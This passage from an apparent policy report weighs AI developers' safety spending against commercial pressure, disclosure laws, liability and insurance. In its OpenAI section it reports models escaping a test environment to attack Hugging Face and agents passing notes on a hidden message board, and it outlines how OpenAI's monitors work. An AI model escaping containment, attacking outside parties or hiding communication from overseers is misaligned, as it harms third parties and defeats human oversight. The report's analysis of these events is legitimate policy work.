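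If a general release in April would have added 5% to Anthropic's revenue, the two-month wait cost about $270 million, based on average revenue in the first half of 2026. The true cost may have been lower, because Anthropic could use scarce chips to serve customers with other models. The restricted release also brought publicity and relationships with large companies. Epoch AI estimated in June that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws (*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*). With that lead, Anthropic could wait two months with little fear of losing customers to an equally capable rival model.

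### Reorganisation at OpenAI

OpenAI closed another team in early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made its leader "chief futurist". OpenAI had set the team up in 2024 to promote its mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity. Some of that work may not count as safety work, and losing seven people would barely change the budget.

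In July OpenAI made a larger change, putting all of its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a research executive who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Such a change could give safety researchers more influence over how the company trains its models, but it could also leave them with a boss whose success depends on making those models more capable.

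The most disputed case concerns OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July as part of "streamlining" before selling shares to the public. OpenAI denied the report and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

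The two accounts agree on more than their headlines suggest. Both say that senior staff handle separate risks, and Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job, but she argued that no single team now saw all the risks together. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for the error in its own story and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. On this evidence, OpenAI changed who was in charge, and perhaps how closely the specialists worked together, but there is no reason to think it spent less on safety.

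OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in October for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press. The dismissals may discourage other employees from raising concerns, which would be a serious harm, but they aren't a spending cut, because the company could hire three replacements at the same pay.

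### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's documents confirm that it also slowed its work for safety reasons that summer. In July, some of its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

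Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In this type of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while other research and product work continued. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called the pause the first time OpenAI had halted any part of development over safety. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and required stronger safeguards before release.

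The lasting expense is monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. The new system's detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

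That could be a large amount of computing power. If the monitored models used 30% of OpenAI's research computing, monitoring them would take another 6%, about the share that Gan reported for all safety research at Anthropic in one week. If OpenAI counts monitoring as safety research, it could also meet the 2023 pledge almost by accident. Monitoring models that used just 11% of its 2025 capacity would have taken more computing power than 20% of the 2023 amount.

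The cost of the pause itself is harder to estimate. OpenAI wrote that the stricter standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million, which OpenAI spends in one to three hours. Idle chips and a later release would have cost far more, although OpenAI could use some of the chips for smaller experiments during the pause.

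OpenAI had several reasons to slow down. Its Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, required stronger safeguards at the Critical level. Another escaped model could have exposed the company to lawsuits just before it sold shares. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, but its announcement lists the attack first among the developments that led to them.

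Critics thought OpenAI should have acted earlier. Tyler Johnson, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) in July that, on a plain reading, the models in the attack had already reached the Critical level. OpenAI did not give a direct answer on whether they had. Before the attack, it had closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest. Forlini reports that its agents had been leaving each other notes on a hidden message board for months. Hugging Face's chief executive said tracking such activity is a basic part of monitoring agents.

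This suggests that OpenAI had been spending too little on monitoring, even by the standard it adopted a few weeks later. Like Target after its 2013 breach, it spent more once an incident made the danger obvious. The pause only delayed OpenAI's plans, and the company has since released Astra models to the public.

### The pressure in late 2026

OpenAI made these decisions while its revenue was rising quickly, but growth may have stalled since. According to a December article in Fortune, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is still growing rapidly. The Next Web reported that it took in about $10 billion in the third quarter. Its operating loss was $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue.

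The company's computing commitments make a long period of flat revenue dangerous. If the $750 billion it has promised through 2030 were spread evenly over the four years from 2027, it would owe about $188 billion a year, almost four times its current revenue. To meet those bills, it would have to grow enormously, raise more money or renegotiate its contracts, all of which would be hard if investors lost confidence in it.

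Share sales add another kind of pressure. Mills (2026) argues in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic need a steady supply of better models to justify their valuations. She cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion expanding AI over five years, which developers will have to earn back while keeping customers from switching to cheaper models that anyone can download. Anthropic is in a stronger position, with plenty of cash and a completed listing.

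These pressures give a developer reasons to release models sooner and move chips from research to paying customers. Closing a safety team would save too little to matter, so a developer in financial trouble would be more likely to shorten tests or reduce monitoring.

### Evidence of actual cuts

Twitter is the only case here with before-and-after figures for safety staff across the company, and they show a real fall while it was heavily in debt. Microsoft's ethics team shrank, but the company said it had more people doing similar work elsewhere. The evidence on OpenAI covers refused requests, shorter tests and changed reporting lines, but includes no total for any year. Critics can reasonably say that OpenAI broke its commitments to the Superalignment team, but the team's closure doesn't show that OpenAI spent less on safety in 2025 than in 2023. It probably spent more, given how fast the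 company grew.

Closing a team can still do damage that doesn't show up in a budget. Kahn's sources said that when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, left OpenAI, Superalignment lost the only person with enough standing to argue for its chips. Researchers spread across product groups may have the same pay and equipment but nobody senior to insist on an inconvenient test. When teams compete for computing power every quarter, the lack of a senior advocate could reduce safety spending long after the reorganisation.

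News reports are also a skewed sample. Journalists seldom write about a safety team that gradually doubles in size, but they do write about one that closes, so a list of closures makes safety spending look worse than it is. But some cuts may never have been reported, because until OpenAI changed its terms in 2024, departing employees risked losing valuable shares under agreements that barred them from criticising the company.

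The decisions that cost Anthropic and OpenAI the most in 2026 both concerned hacking. A model that can break into well-protected systems threatens its developer's own network, large customers and relations with the government, so the developer bears much more of the loss than it would from a slower or less visible danger. Both cases show that a developer can accept an expensive delay despite strong competition, but neither is strong evidence that it would give up as much to prevent harm that falls only on strangers.

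Almost all of these cases at AI developers happened during a boom, when investors kept supplying money and the scarce resources were chips and time. They therefore resemble the mines in a price boom more than the indebted factories of 2008. Twitter's experience suggests that a company in distress protects frontline safety staff better than the rest of its workforce but cuts the engineers. However, Twitter is one company with an unusual owner, and neither it nor the chatbot company Character.AI, which declared bankruptcy in October 2026, was a leading AI developer.

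If OpenAI's revenue stayed flat, its new monitoring would be an early test of whether the company keeps spending on safety. The monitoring uses about 20 chips for every 100 that run the models it covers. Switching it off would free about a sixth of the combined total for other work within days, with no layoffs to announce.

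## Do disclosure rules make companies spend more on safety?

Studies of other industries suggest that disclosure rules raise safety effort, usually by a modest amount. If OpenAI switched off its new monitoring to save computing power, outsiders might not find out for months. A disclosure rule could discourage such a cut by allowing customers, investors and regulators to react. But the main AI laws cover procedures and incidents, and none appears to require developers to publish what they spend on safety.

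### How disclosure could change a budget

Customers may leave a company when they learn that it has been careless. In the worked example, if news of a theft also lost the developer $100 million of business, its best security budget would rise from $24.7 million to $29.0 million.

Investors can react to disclosures too. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) describes earlier research on a US programme that makes companies report their toxic emissions. The companies' share prices fell by 0.3% when the first reports came out, and those with the largest falls later cut their emissions the most.

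Employees and regulators may also use published figures on safety spending. Safety researchers have other job offers, so a developer that had to publish a cut might lose researchers it wanted to keep. A regulator could use the figures to decide which developer to question first. Boards could also compare their company's spending with its rivals', which could lead them to raise or lower it. A developer that discovers it spends twice as much as everyone else may decide to spend less.

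Shared incident reports can also help a company spend better. If three developers report that thieves got in through the same kind of contractor account, a fourth knows what to fix. In the earlier example, a forecast based on other companies' breaches could make it worth hiring the security consultants a month sooner. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, cited that research to justify its 2023 rule on cyber incidents, according to the University of Maryland School of Public Policy.

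### How disclosure could fail

A company can often satisfy a disclosure rule with statements so vague that they would be true of any company. Investors seem to discount some of these statements. *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital* found that companies that disclosed security investments could raise money more easily, and that those with the fewest boilerplate statements benefited most.

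A duty to report problems can also discourage a company from looking for them. Suppose $1 million of monitoring would find ten incidents a year and save a developer $2 million by catching them early. The monitoring is worth buying. But if the developer must report each incident, and each report costs it $200,000 in lost business, the total cost of monitoring rises to $3 million, which is more than it saves.

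Companies may also move money towards whatever a disclosure rule covers. Many US breach laws excuse a company from notifying customers if the lost data was encrypted. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, cites research by Miller and Tucker showing that hospitals encrypted more data in states with breach laws. Encryption limits the damage from a break-in but doesn't prevent one. An AI developer might similarly move chips from long-term research, which its public reports don't cover, to the tests whose results it has to publish.

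Finally, a company can do less safety work of its own by relying on what others disclose. When a developer pays to investigate an escaped model and discloses the findings, its rivals can read them for free.

### Breach notification laws

California passed the first US law requiring companies to tell customers about stolen data in 2002, and every other state had followed by 2018. Because the states acted at different times, researchers can compare those that already had a law with those that didn't.

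Romanosky and colleagues tested whether disclosure laws reduce identity theft, using complaints from all 50 states between 2002 and 2009, by which time 45 states had a law. They compared each state with itself before and after its law, allowing for nationwide trends and for differences in income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. In their manuscript, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 5.7%, with a margin of error from 1.7% to 9.8%. The published version gives 6.1%. Stricter laws did not reduce it more than lenient ones.

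The complaints covered identity theft from every source, including stolen wallets. Corporate breaches caused at most about 30% of the cases with a known cause. If the laws affected only those cases, breach-related theft must have fallen by roughly a fifth. That seems like a large drop, given that 44% of identity theft victims in one survey had ignored the notification letters. The true effect may therefore be near the lower end of the range.

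Identity theft is also an outcome, so a drop in it doesn't show whether companies spent more. The drop could have happened because customers froze their credit reports.

Murciano-Goroff comes closer to measuring effort. Companies' web servers usually reveal which version of their software they run, and the Internet Archive has stored that information for years. He used it to track 213,810 companies and found that the California law led those based in the state to run server software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer, or about ten days on average. Among the 1,000 most popular websites, the difference was about a month.

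Updating a server takes staff time and sometimes means taking a website offline, so updates are a reasonable proxy for a small part of security spending. The comparison probably understates the law's effect, because companies based elsewhere also had to obey it if they had Californian customers. Even so, Murciano-Goroff calls the impact modest. If the developer in the worked example increased its whole security budget by 2.8%, it would spend an extra $0.7 million. The gap between the budget that is best for the developer and the one that is best for society is $97 million.

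Two other studies look at investment more directly. Ashraf and Sunder (2023), in *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, found that companies were more likely to increase security investment and to have a security officer after their state passed a disclosure law. Their cost of raising money from shareholders also fell. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* found that investment rose where the laws were stricter and at companies with a higher risk of a breach. It also found that insiders made larger trading profits after the laws passed, with the increase concentrated at risky companies and at those that didn't invest more.

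More spending doesn't guarantee fewer breaches. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) found no fall in the number or size of breaches, whatever the type of company or law, and suggests that inconsistent standards and poor publicity may be why. But notification laws also reveal breaches that companies would once have kept quiet, so security could improve while the recorded number stayed the same.

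Customers may not punish companies much. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) found no fall in revenue at 302 stores after a data breach was disclosed. Romanosky and colleagues give the example of the retailer TJ Maxx, which reported costs of $178 million after a breach involving more than 47 million customer records. A year later, its quarterly profits were up 47%.

### Mine safety in financial reports

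The best evidence that disclosure can change safety comes from US mines. After an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people in April 2010, Congress required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety violations in their quarterly and annual financial reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, US companies must also file a special notice within four business days. The government had already published the same information online for years, so the law only made it more prominent.

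*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines owned by the 151 companies covered by the law with mines it didn't cover. Safety violations per hour of inspection fell by 11% at the covered mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13%. Violations that companies didn't have to report did not increase, so inspectors were probably not just downgrading serious violations to minor ones.

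Coal miners at the covered mines also produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. Unlike injuries, which are an outcome, this lost output is close to a measure of spending, because the mines gave up that revenue for safety. At the third quarter's pace, 0.9% of Anthropic's revenue would be about $610 million a year, nearly as much as the company's estimated computing costs for safety research.

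A law passed after a disaster is hard to evaluate because public anger might have made well-known companies more careful anyway. Christensen and colleagues therefore checked a 2006 mine safety law, which also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine. The two groups of mines responded to it in the same way, and they had also followed similar trends for the decade before 2010.

The disclosure rule's effect, a 13% fall in injuries, didn't depend on how short of money the owners were. Financial pressure seems to raise injuries by about as much, so a prominent disclosure rule might offset much of the increase in a bad year.

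A rule that makes a company's disclosures more prominent may achieve much less with AI developers than with mine owners, because AI developers mostly report on themselves. Government inspectors visit each surface mine at least twice a year and each underground mine at least four times, and they write up the violations that the owner must disclose.

### Security reports for investors

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 made executives vouch for their companies' internal controls. It didn't require them to discuss computer security, but many began to. Gordon, Loeb and two co-authors examined more than 27,000 annual filings from 2000 to 2004 and found that disclosure of security activities more than doubled after the act, as the University of Maryland's Smith School reports in *Information security disclosures after Sarbanes-Oxely* (2007). Gordon warned that companies were not raising their spending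 in proportion to the growing importance of security.

The SEC's 2023 rule requires a listed company to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The company must also describe in its annual report how it manages cyber risk and who is responsible. The rule doesn't require it to disclose its security budget.

Researchers have so far mostly studied what companies disclose. Haapamäki and Sihvonen, in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, analysed the text of 3,440 of the new annual statements. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* found that companies became more likely to report breaches to the SEC and so disclosed them far sooner. Neither study shows that security spending rose. In the IANS surveys, growth in security budgets halved in 2025, the rule's second full year. The rule didn't produce a boom in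 spending, though it may have prevented a sharper slowdown.

Intelligize's *Cyber Disclosure Rules Yet to Cause Market Declines Once Feared* reports that companies' share prices fell only minimally after they disclosed cyber incidents. This weakens one of the main arguments that disclosure rules increase spending, namely that companies would spend more to avoid such losses.

The rule's future is uncertain. Five banking groups petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to repeal the duty to report incidents. In April 2026, financial trade groups asked it to drop the cyber disclosure rules altogether (SIFMA, *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K*). The groups argue that older rules would still require companies to disclose material risks, according to the law blog Free Writings & Perspectives. If the SEC keeps the rules, they want it to limit reports to incidents that cause actual harm. One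 commissioner has also suggested simplifying the annual statement, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*. As of early December 2026, the SEC did not appear to have proposed a repeal, and the rule still applied.

The SEC's disclosure rule has also covered Anthropic since the company listed its shares in November. But the rule applies only to material incidents, meaning those that matter to investors. A theft that cost Anthropic $500 million would be less than 0.04% of its market value, so the company could perhaps argue that it wasn't material, even if outsiders stood to lose billions.

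### What AI developers must disclose

Three US states have passed disclosure laws for developers of the most capable models. The laws' main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, protect unreleased model weights and respond to incidents, and to review it every year. According to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?*, they must also publish the results of their risk assessments before releasing a model. The law firm ZwillGen puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

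Developers send the state summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, but the text of the bill, the California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Models*, exempts these summaries and the incident reports from public records requests. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million and limited some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. Under the final law, developers must report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury, so the developer in the worked example could have its best model stolen without having to report it.

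New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar publication duties. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers will pay for this oversight, but the final act dropped a requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that legislators also cut the maximum fines by 90%.

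Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor, who can have no financial interest in the company, checks whether the developer has followed its own framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, according to a guide by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

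The European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes these duties in more detail. Developers that sign it send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and, before releasing a model, a report on its risks. They publish summaries only where necessary. Unlike California's law, the code requires them to report the theft of model weights even if it causes no further harm, and to do so within five days.

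| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Who receives the report | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Emergency management agency and attorney general; police or public safety authorities in the 24-hour cases | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
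| EU AI Act | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these laws appears to require a developer to disclose its safety budget, the size of its safety teams or the computing power they use. The EU's code comes closest, because it commits developers to giving the people responsible for managing risks enough staff, money and computing power, but it doesn't require them to publish the amounts.

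### Small fines and large ones

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Even if every theft led to a fine of that size, the developer's best security budget in the worked example would rise by only about $45,000.

The EU's fines could increase safety spending much more. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue matches the third quarter's, it will take in about $50 billion in 2026, so the maximum fine, 3% of revenue, would be $1.5 billion. If a theft were certain to bring that fine, the best budget for the company would rise from $24.7 million to $69.4 million, a little under halfway to the $121.4 million that is best for society. But the European Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026, and it would rarely impose the maximum.

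The state fines are for failures such as not publishing a required document, not reporting an incident or not following the developer's own framework. None of these laws punishes a developer just for being the victim of a theft. If reporting an incident would cost a developer $100 million of business, a $1 million fine gives it little reason to report honestly. California reduces the incentive to hide incidents by keeping the reports confidential, but this also prevents customers and investors from reacting to them.

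Investors could impose a much larger penalty than the states. In the mining study, a mine owner's share price fell by 0.41% on average after the company reported an imminent danger. A fall of that size from Anthropic's value at its listing would be $5.7 billion. Shareholders may care less about a failed safety test than about a mine that inspectors could close, but even a hundredth of that loss would far exceed the largest state fine.

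### Making a cut visible

To reveal a cut in safety spending during a downturn, a disclosure rule would have to require amounts as well as descriptions. Ordinary accounts are little help because they combine safety computing with everything else, as Anthropic's prospectus shows. The most useful figures would be the number of specialist safety staff, the computing power used for safety research and for monitoring, and the number of days spent testing each new model.

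Developers would need to report these figures every quarter. In an annual report, a developer that halved its safety computing in the spring and made up the difference in the summer would show a normal total, even though a model released in between had received less scrutiny. Monitoring can stop within days, so even a quarterly report might come too late. A rule modeled on the SEC's four-day notices could require developers to tell a regulator promptly whenever they reduced monitoring by more than, say, a fifth.

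Developers should disclose both the amount of safety work they do and its share of their total work, because one can rise while the other falls, as apparently happened at Twitter. They should also define safety work the same way each year, because they could otherwise hide a cut by counting product engineers as safety staff. A developer that changes its definition should have to recalculate the previous year's figures.

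Developers could object that disclosure would show rivals how much computing power they have. Publishing only the percentage change in safety computing would largely solve that problem. For example, a developer could report that its safety computing fell by 40% from the same quarter last year without disclosing the total.

Someone outside the company would have to check the numbers. The Illinois audits could do this only if the developer's framework contains numbers. A developer that expects a bad year can loosen its framework first and then pass the audit. The states can also fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to leave firm numbers out. Legislators would therefore have to require the figures directly.

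Because the $500 million threshold depends on the previous year's revenue, a smaller developer whose sales collapsed could escape the main state duties a year later, when it might be cutting safety spending the most. A law could avoid this by covering a developer for several years after its revenue falls, or for as long as people use its most capable models.

Publishing safety budgets could also backfire. Investors who sold shares in dangerous mines were responding to violations, not budgets, and shareholders in a loss-making developer might welcome a smaller safety budget as a sign of discipline. Analysts could ask why the developer spends more on safety than its rivals. If developers reported the length of their tests and the results of outside audits alongside their spending, they would find it harder to present a cut as a gain in efficiency.

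## Does liability make companies spend more, and what if they cannot pay?

Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes to others, so it can raise safety spending even when customers and investors ignore safety. Evidence from polluting industries suggests that it does so while the company has enough assets to lose. If damages would exceed everything the company owns, it gains nothing by preventing the part it could never pay. A bad year leaves the company with less, so it reaches that point at a lower level of damages.

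### How liability changes the budget

In the worked example, a theft costs the developer $500 million and outsiders $4.5 billion. If the developer must compensate outsiders in full, the whole $5 billion counts as its own loss, and its best security budget rises from $24.7 million to $121.4 million, the level that is best for society. Liability therefore deals directly with the externality, as the law professor Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). The government doesn't need to know how well each security measure works, because the developer has its own reason to find out.

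Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger owner, who must pay if the tiger hurts anyone, even after taking precautions. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. US judges sometimes decide what was reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented. This is the Gordon–Loeb stopping rule applied to the social loss, so a perfectly informed court would require the developer to spend $121.4 million, and spending less would expose it to the full damages.

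Both rules lead to the same budget in the example, but real courts can't see everything a developer does. A judge can check whether the developer skipped a test that its rivals ran, but it is much harder to show that it should have invented a better test or waited six months before training the model. A developer facing only negligence claims will therefore favour precautions that look good in court. Strict liability rewards anything that reduces harm, including research and delay.

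Weil prefers strict liability for AI, and in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* he objects that current US law makes victims prove negligence. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) reaches a similar view by comparing AI with activities that are dangerous no matter how carefully people do them. US courts already apply strict liability to some of these activities, such as blasting with dynamite.

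Under either rule, victims have to show who caused their loss. Someone attacked with malware may never learn that an AI model helped write it, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. If outsiders in the worked example recovered only half their losses on average, the developer's best budget would be $84.9 million.

### When damages exceed the company's assets

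Economists call a company judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay the damages a court could award. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the problem in 1986. A company with $2 billion loses $2 billion whether it causes $2 billion of harm or $5 billion, because bankruptcy ends its obligation to pay the rest. It therefore chooses its safety budget as if the larger harm were only $2 billion.

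The following figures apply this to the worked example under strict liability, assuming that the developer's own $500 million loss uses up part of its assets before it pays anyone else:

| Most the developer can lose | Best security budget | Chance of theft | Share of outsiders' losses it could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion or more | $121.4 million | 2.8% | 100% |
| $2 billion | $69.4 million | 4.5% | 33% |
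| $1 billion | $43.2 million | 6.3% | 11% |
| $500 million | $24.7 million | 8.9% | 0% |

If a downturn cuts what the developer can lose from $2 billion to $1 billion, its best budget falls from $69.4 million to $43.2 million, although the danger to outsiders is the same. A shortage of cash that made each dollar of security cost the developer $1.50, as in the earlier example, would lower the budget further, to $31.6 million. The developer would have even less reason to spend if it might fail before the harm occurs.

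Liability for less than half of the loss still achieves about 86% of the available improvement. With $2 billion at stake, the developer's spending plus everyone's expected losses total $293 million, compared with $472 million without liability and $263 million at the best possible budget. Partial liability achieves this much because the first extra dollars of security prevent the most harm.

Negligence can work better than strict liability for a company in this position, up to a point. As a company gets poorer, strict liability weakens gradually, while negligence can keep its full effect for a while and then lose most of it at once. Suppose a court requires the full $121.4 million of security. Complying costs the developer $135.5 million a year, including its own remaining expected loss. If it has $2 billion to lose, ignoring the standard and risking bankruptcy costs at least $158.9 million,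 so it complies. If it has $1 billion to lose, ignoring the standard costs only $106.5 million, so it cuts its security budget to $43.2 million. The developer stops complying when it has less than about $1.5 billion to lose.

Anthropic, with $131 billion in cash, could pay for the theft in this example many times over. Its cash would fall short only in a much larger disaster. But its ability to pay also depends on what else it owes. A developer might fail with $100 billion of assets, $400 billion of debts to computing suppliers and a $5 billion bill for a stolen model. If all its creditors ranked equally, the victims would get about 25 cents for each dollar they were owed. Long computing contracts can therefore make a large company judgment-proof even when the damages are smaller than its cash balance.

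### Evidence from polluting industries

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied what happened when parent companies became less likely to pay for their subsidiaries' pollution. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent company isn't responsible for cleaning up a subsidiary's site merely because it controls the subsidiary. Some regional courts had applied tougher rules, so the decision newly protected parents in those regions and changed little elsewhere.

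Akey and Appel compared toxic emissions from the two groups of plants before and after the ruling. Emissions rose 5% to 9% at subsidiaries whose parents gained protection, relative to the others. Production didn't explain the increase. The companies seem to have invested less in equipment and processes that reduce pollution, and that investment is close to a direct measure of safety spending. The effect varied with the risk of insolvency, as the judgment-proof theory predicts.

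The study uses emissions data that companies report themselves, and a company that feels safer from lawsuits might report more honestly. It also measures the effect of reducing liability, and a new liability law might not have an equally large effect in the other direction. Still, it compares many similar plants at the same time, which is stronger evidence than any AI study provides.

Boomhower (2019) studied the opposite change in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*. Oil and gas producers in Texas must plug wells they have finished using, because an unplugged well can leak into groundwater. Small producers sometimes went bankrupt and left the job to the state. In the early 2000s, Texas made all producers post a bond, a financial guarantee that the state can use if the producer doesn't clean up. A company with up to ten wells needed a $25,000 bond, and one with 100 or more needed a $250,000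 bond.

The rule immediately drove about 6% of producers out of business. Most were small, and they tended to have poor environmental records. Among the producers that stayed, the smallest 80% cut oil production by about 5% on average, while the largest kept producing as before. Groundwater protection and other environmental outcomes improved sharply among small producers. Larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production.

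A bond issuer charges a careless producer more or refuses to cover it. Part of the improvement in Texas therefore came from the worst companies leaving, and part from the others taking more care. An AI bond could work the same way, but it would be harder to price because nobody has cost estimates for AI accidents comparable to those Texas had for plugging wells.

### What injured people can collect from Character.AI

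Character.AI let people, including many teenagers, talk to chatbots that played invented characters. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* recounts that families sued the company after teenagers harmed or killed themselves. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Giving up those users was a form of safety spending, and the lawsuits probably contributed to the decision, although regulators and legislators were also pressing the company.

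Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It blamed high costs, as well as potential liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators, in papers quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It had more than $50 million of debt and planned an auction with an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In December, the company announced a winning bid for its platform of over $32 million, subject to court approval.

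A Chapter 11 filing automatically halts most private lawsuits against the company. Injured people have to submit claims in the bankruptcy case, where they normally rank with suppliers and other unsecured creditors. Lenders with collateral and the lawyers running the case get paid first. A buyer can usually take over the company's business free of old claims, so the injured people and other unsecured creditors share what remains of the sale proceeds. If the company has liability insurance, the injured people may also be able to collect from it.

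Suppose the $50 million of debt excludes injury claims, and those come to another $200 million, a figure invented for illustration. Even if every creditor ranked equally and the bankruptcy cost nothing, $32 million would cover only 13 cents of each dollar owed. The sale price suggests how little the company had left to lose. By comparison, investors once valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion. If the developer in the worked example had only $32 million at stake, it would spend nothing on security, because the first dollar would save it only 32 cents.

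Several families sued both Character.AI and Google, a richer company that licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders in 2024. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision on the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, a bankruptcy plan generally can't cancel claims against a third party such as Google unless the claimants agree. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle several of the suits on undisclosed terms. People injured by a small developer without such a partner would have nobody else to sue.

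State governments can still enforce safety rules against a bankrupt company. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with child safety, privacy and other problems. TechSpot reported in November that 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. Character.AI said it would not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. Such conditions protect users, but they can lower the price a buyer will pay, leaving less money for people the company has already hurt.

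### Compulsory insurance

A government can require developers to insure against the harm they might cause. The insurer pays the victims if the developer can't. It also charges a yearly premium, so the developer pays for a dangerous model before anything goes wrong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the insurance must be compulsory because a company that couldn't pay damages has little reason to insure against them.

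The developer with $1 billion to lose might be required to insure the full $4.5 billion loss to outsiders. If the insurer can see exactly how good the security is, each improvement lowers the premium by as much as it reduces outsiders' expected losses. The developer then spends $121.4 million on security, the same amount it would spend with unlimited assets. It also pays a premium of about $127 million plus the insurer's costs.

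If the insurer can't judge the developer's security and bases the premium on revenue instead, better security no longer reduces the premium. The insurer pays for all the harm to outsiders, so the developer has only its own $500 million to protect. It spends $24.7 million on security, compared with $43.2 million without insurance. The victims are more likely to get their money, but the theft is also more likely to happen.

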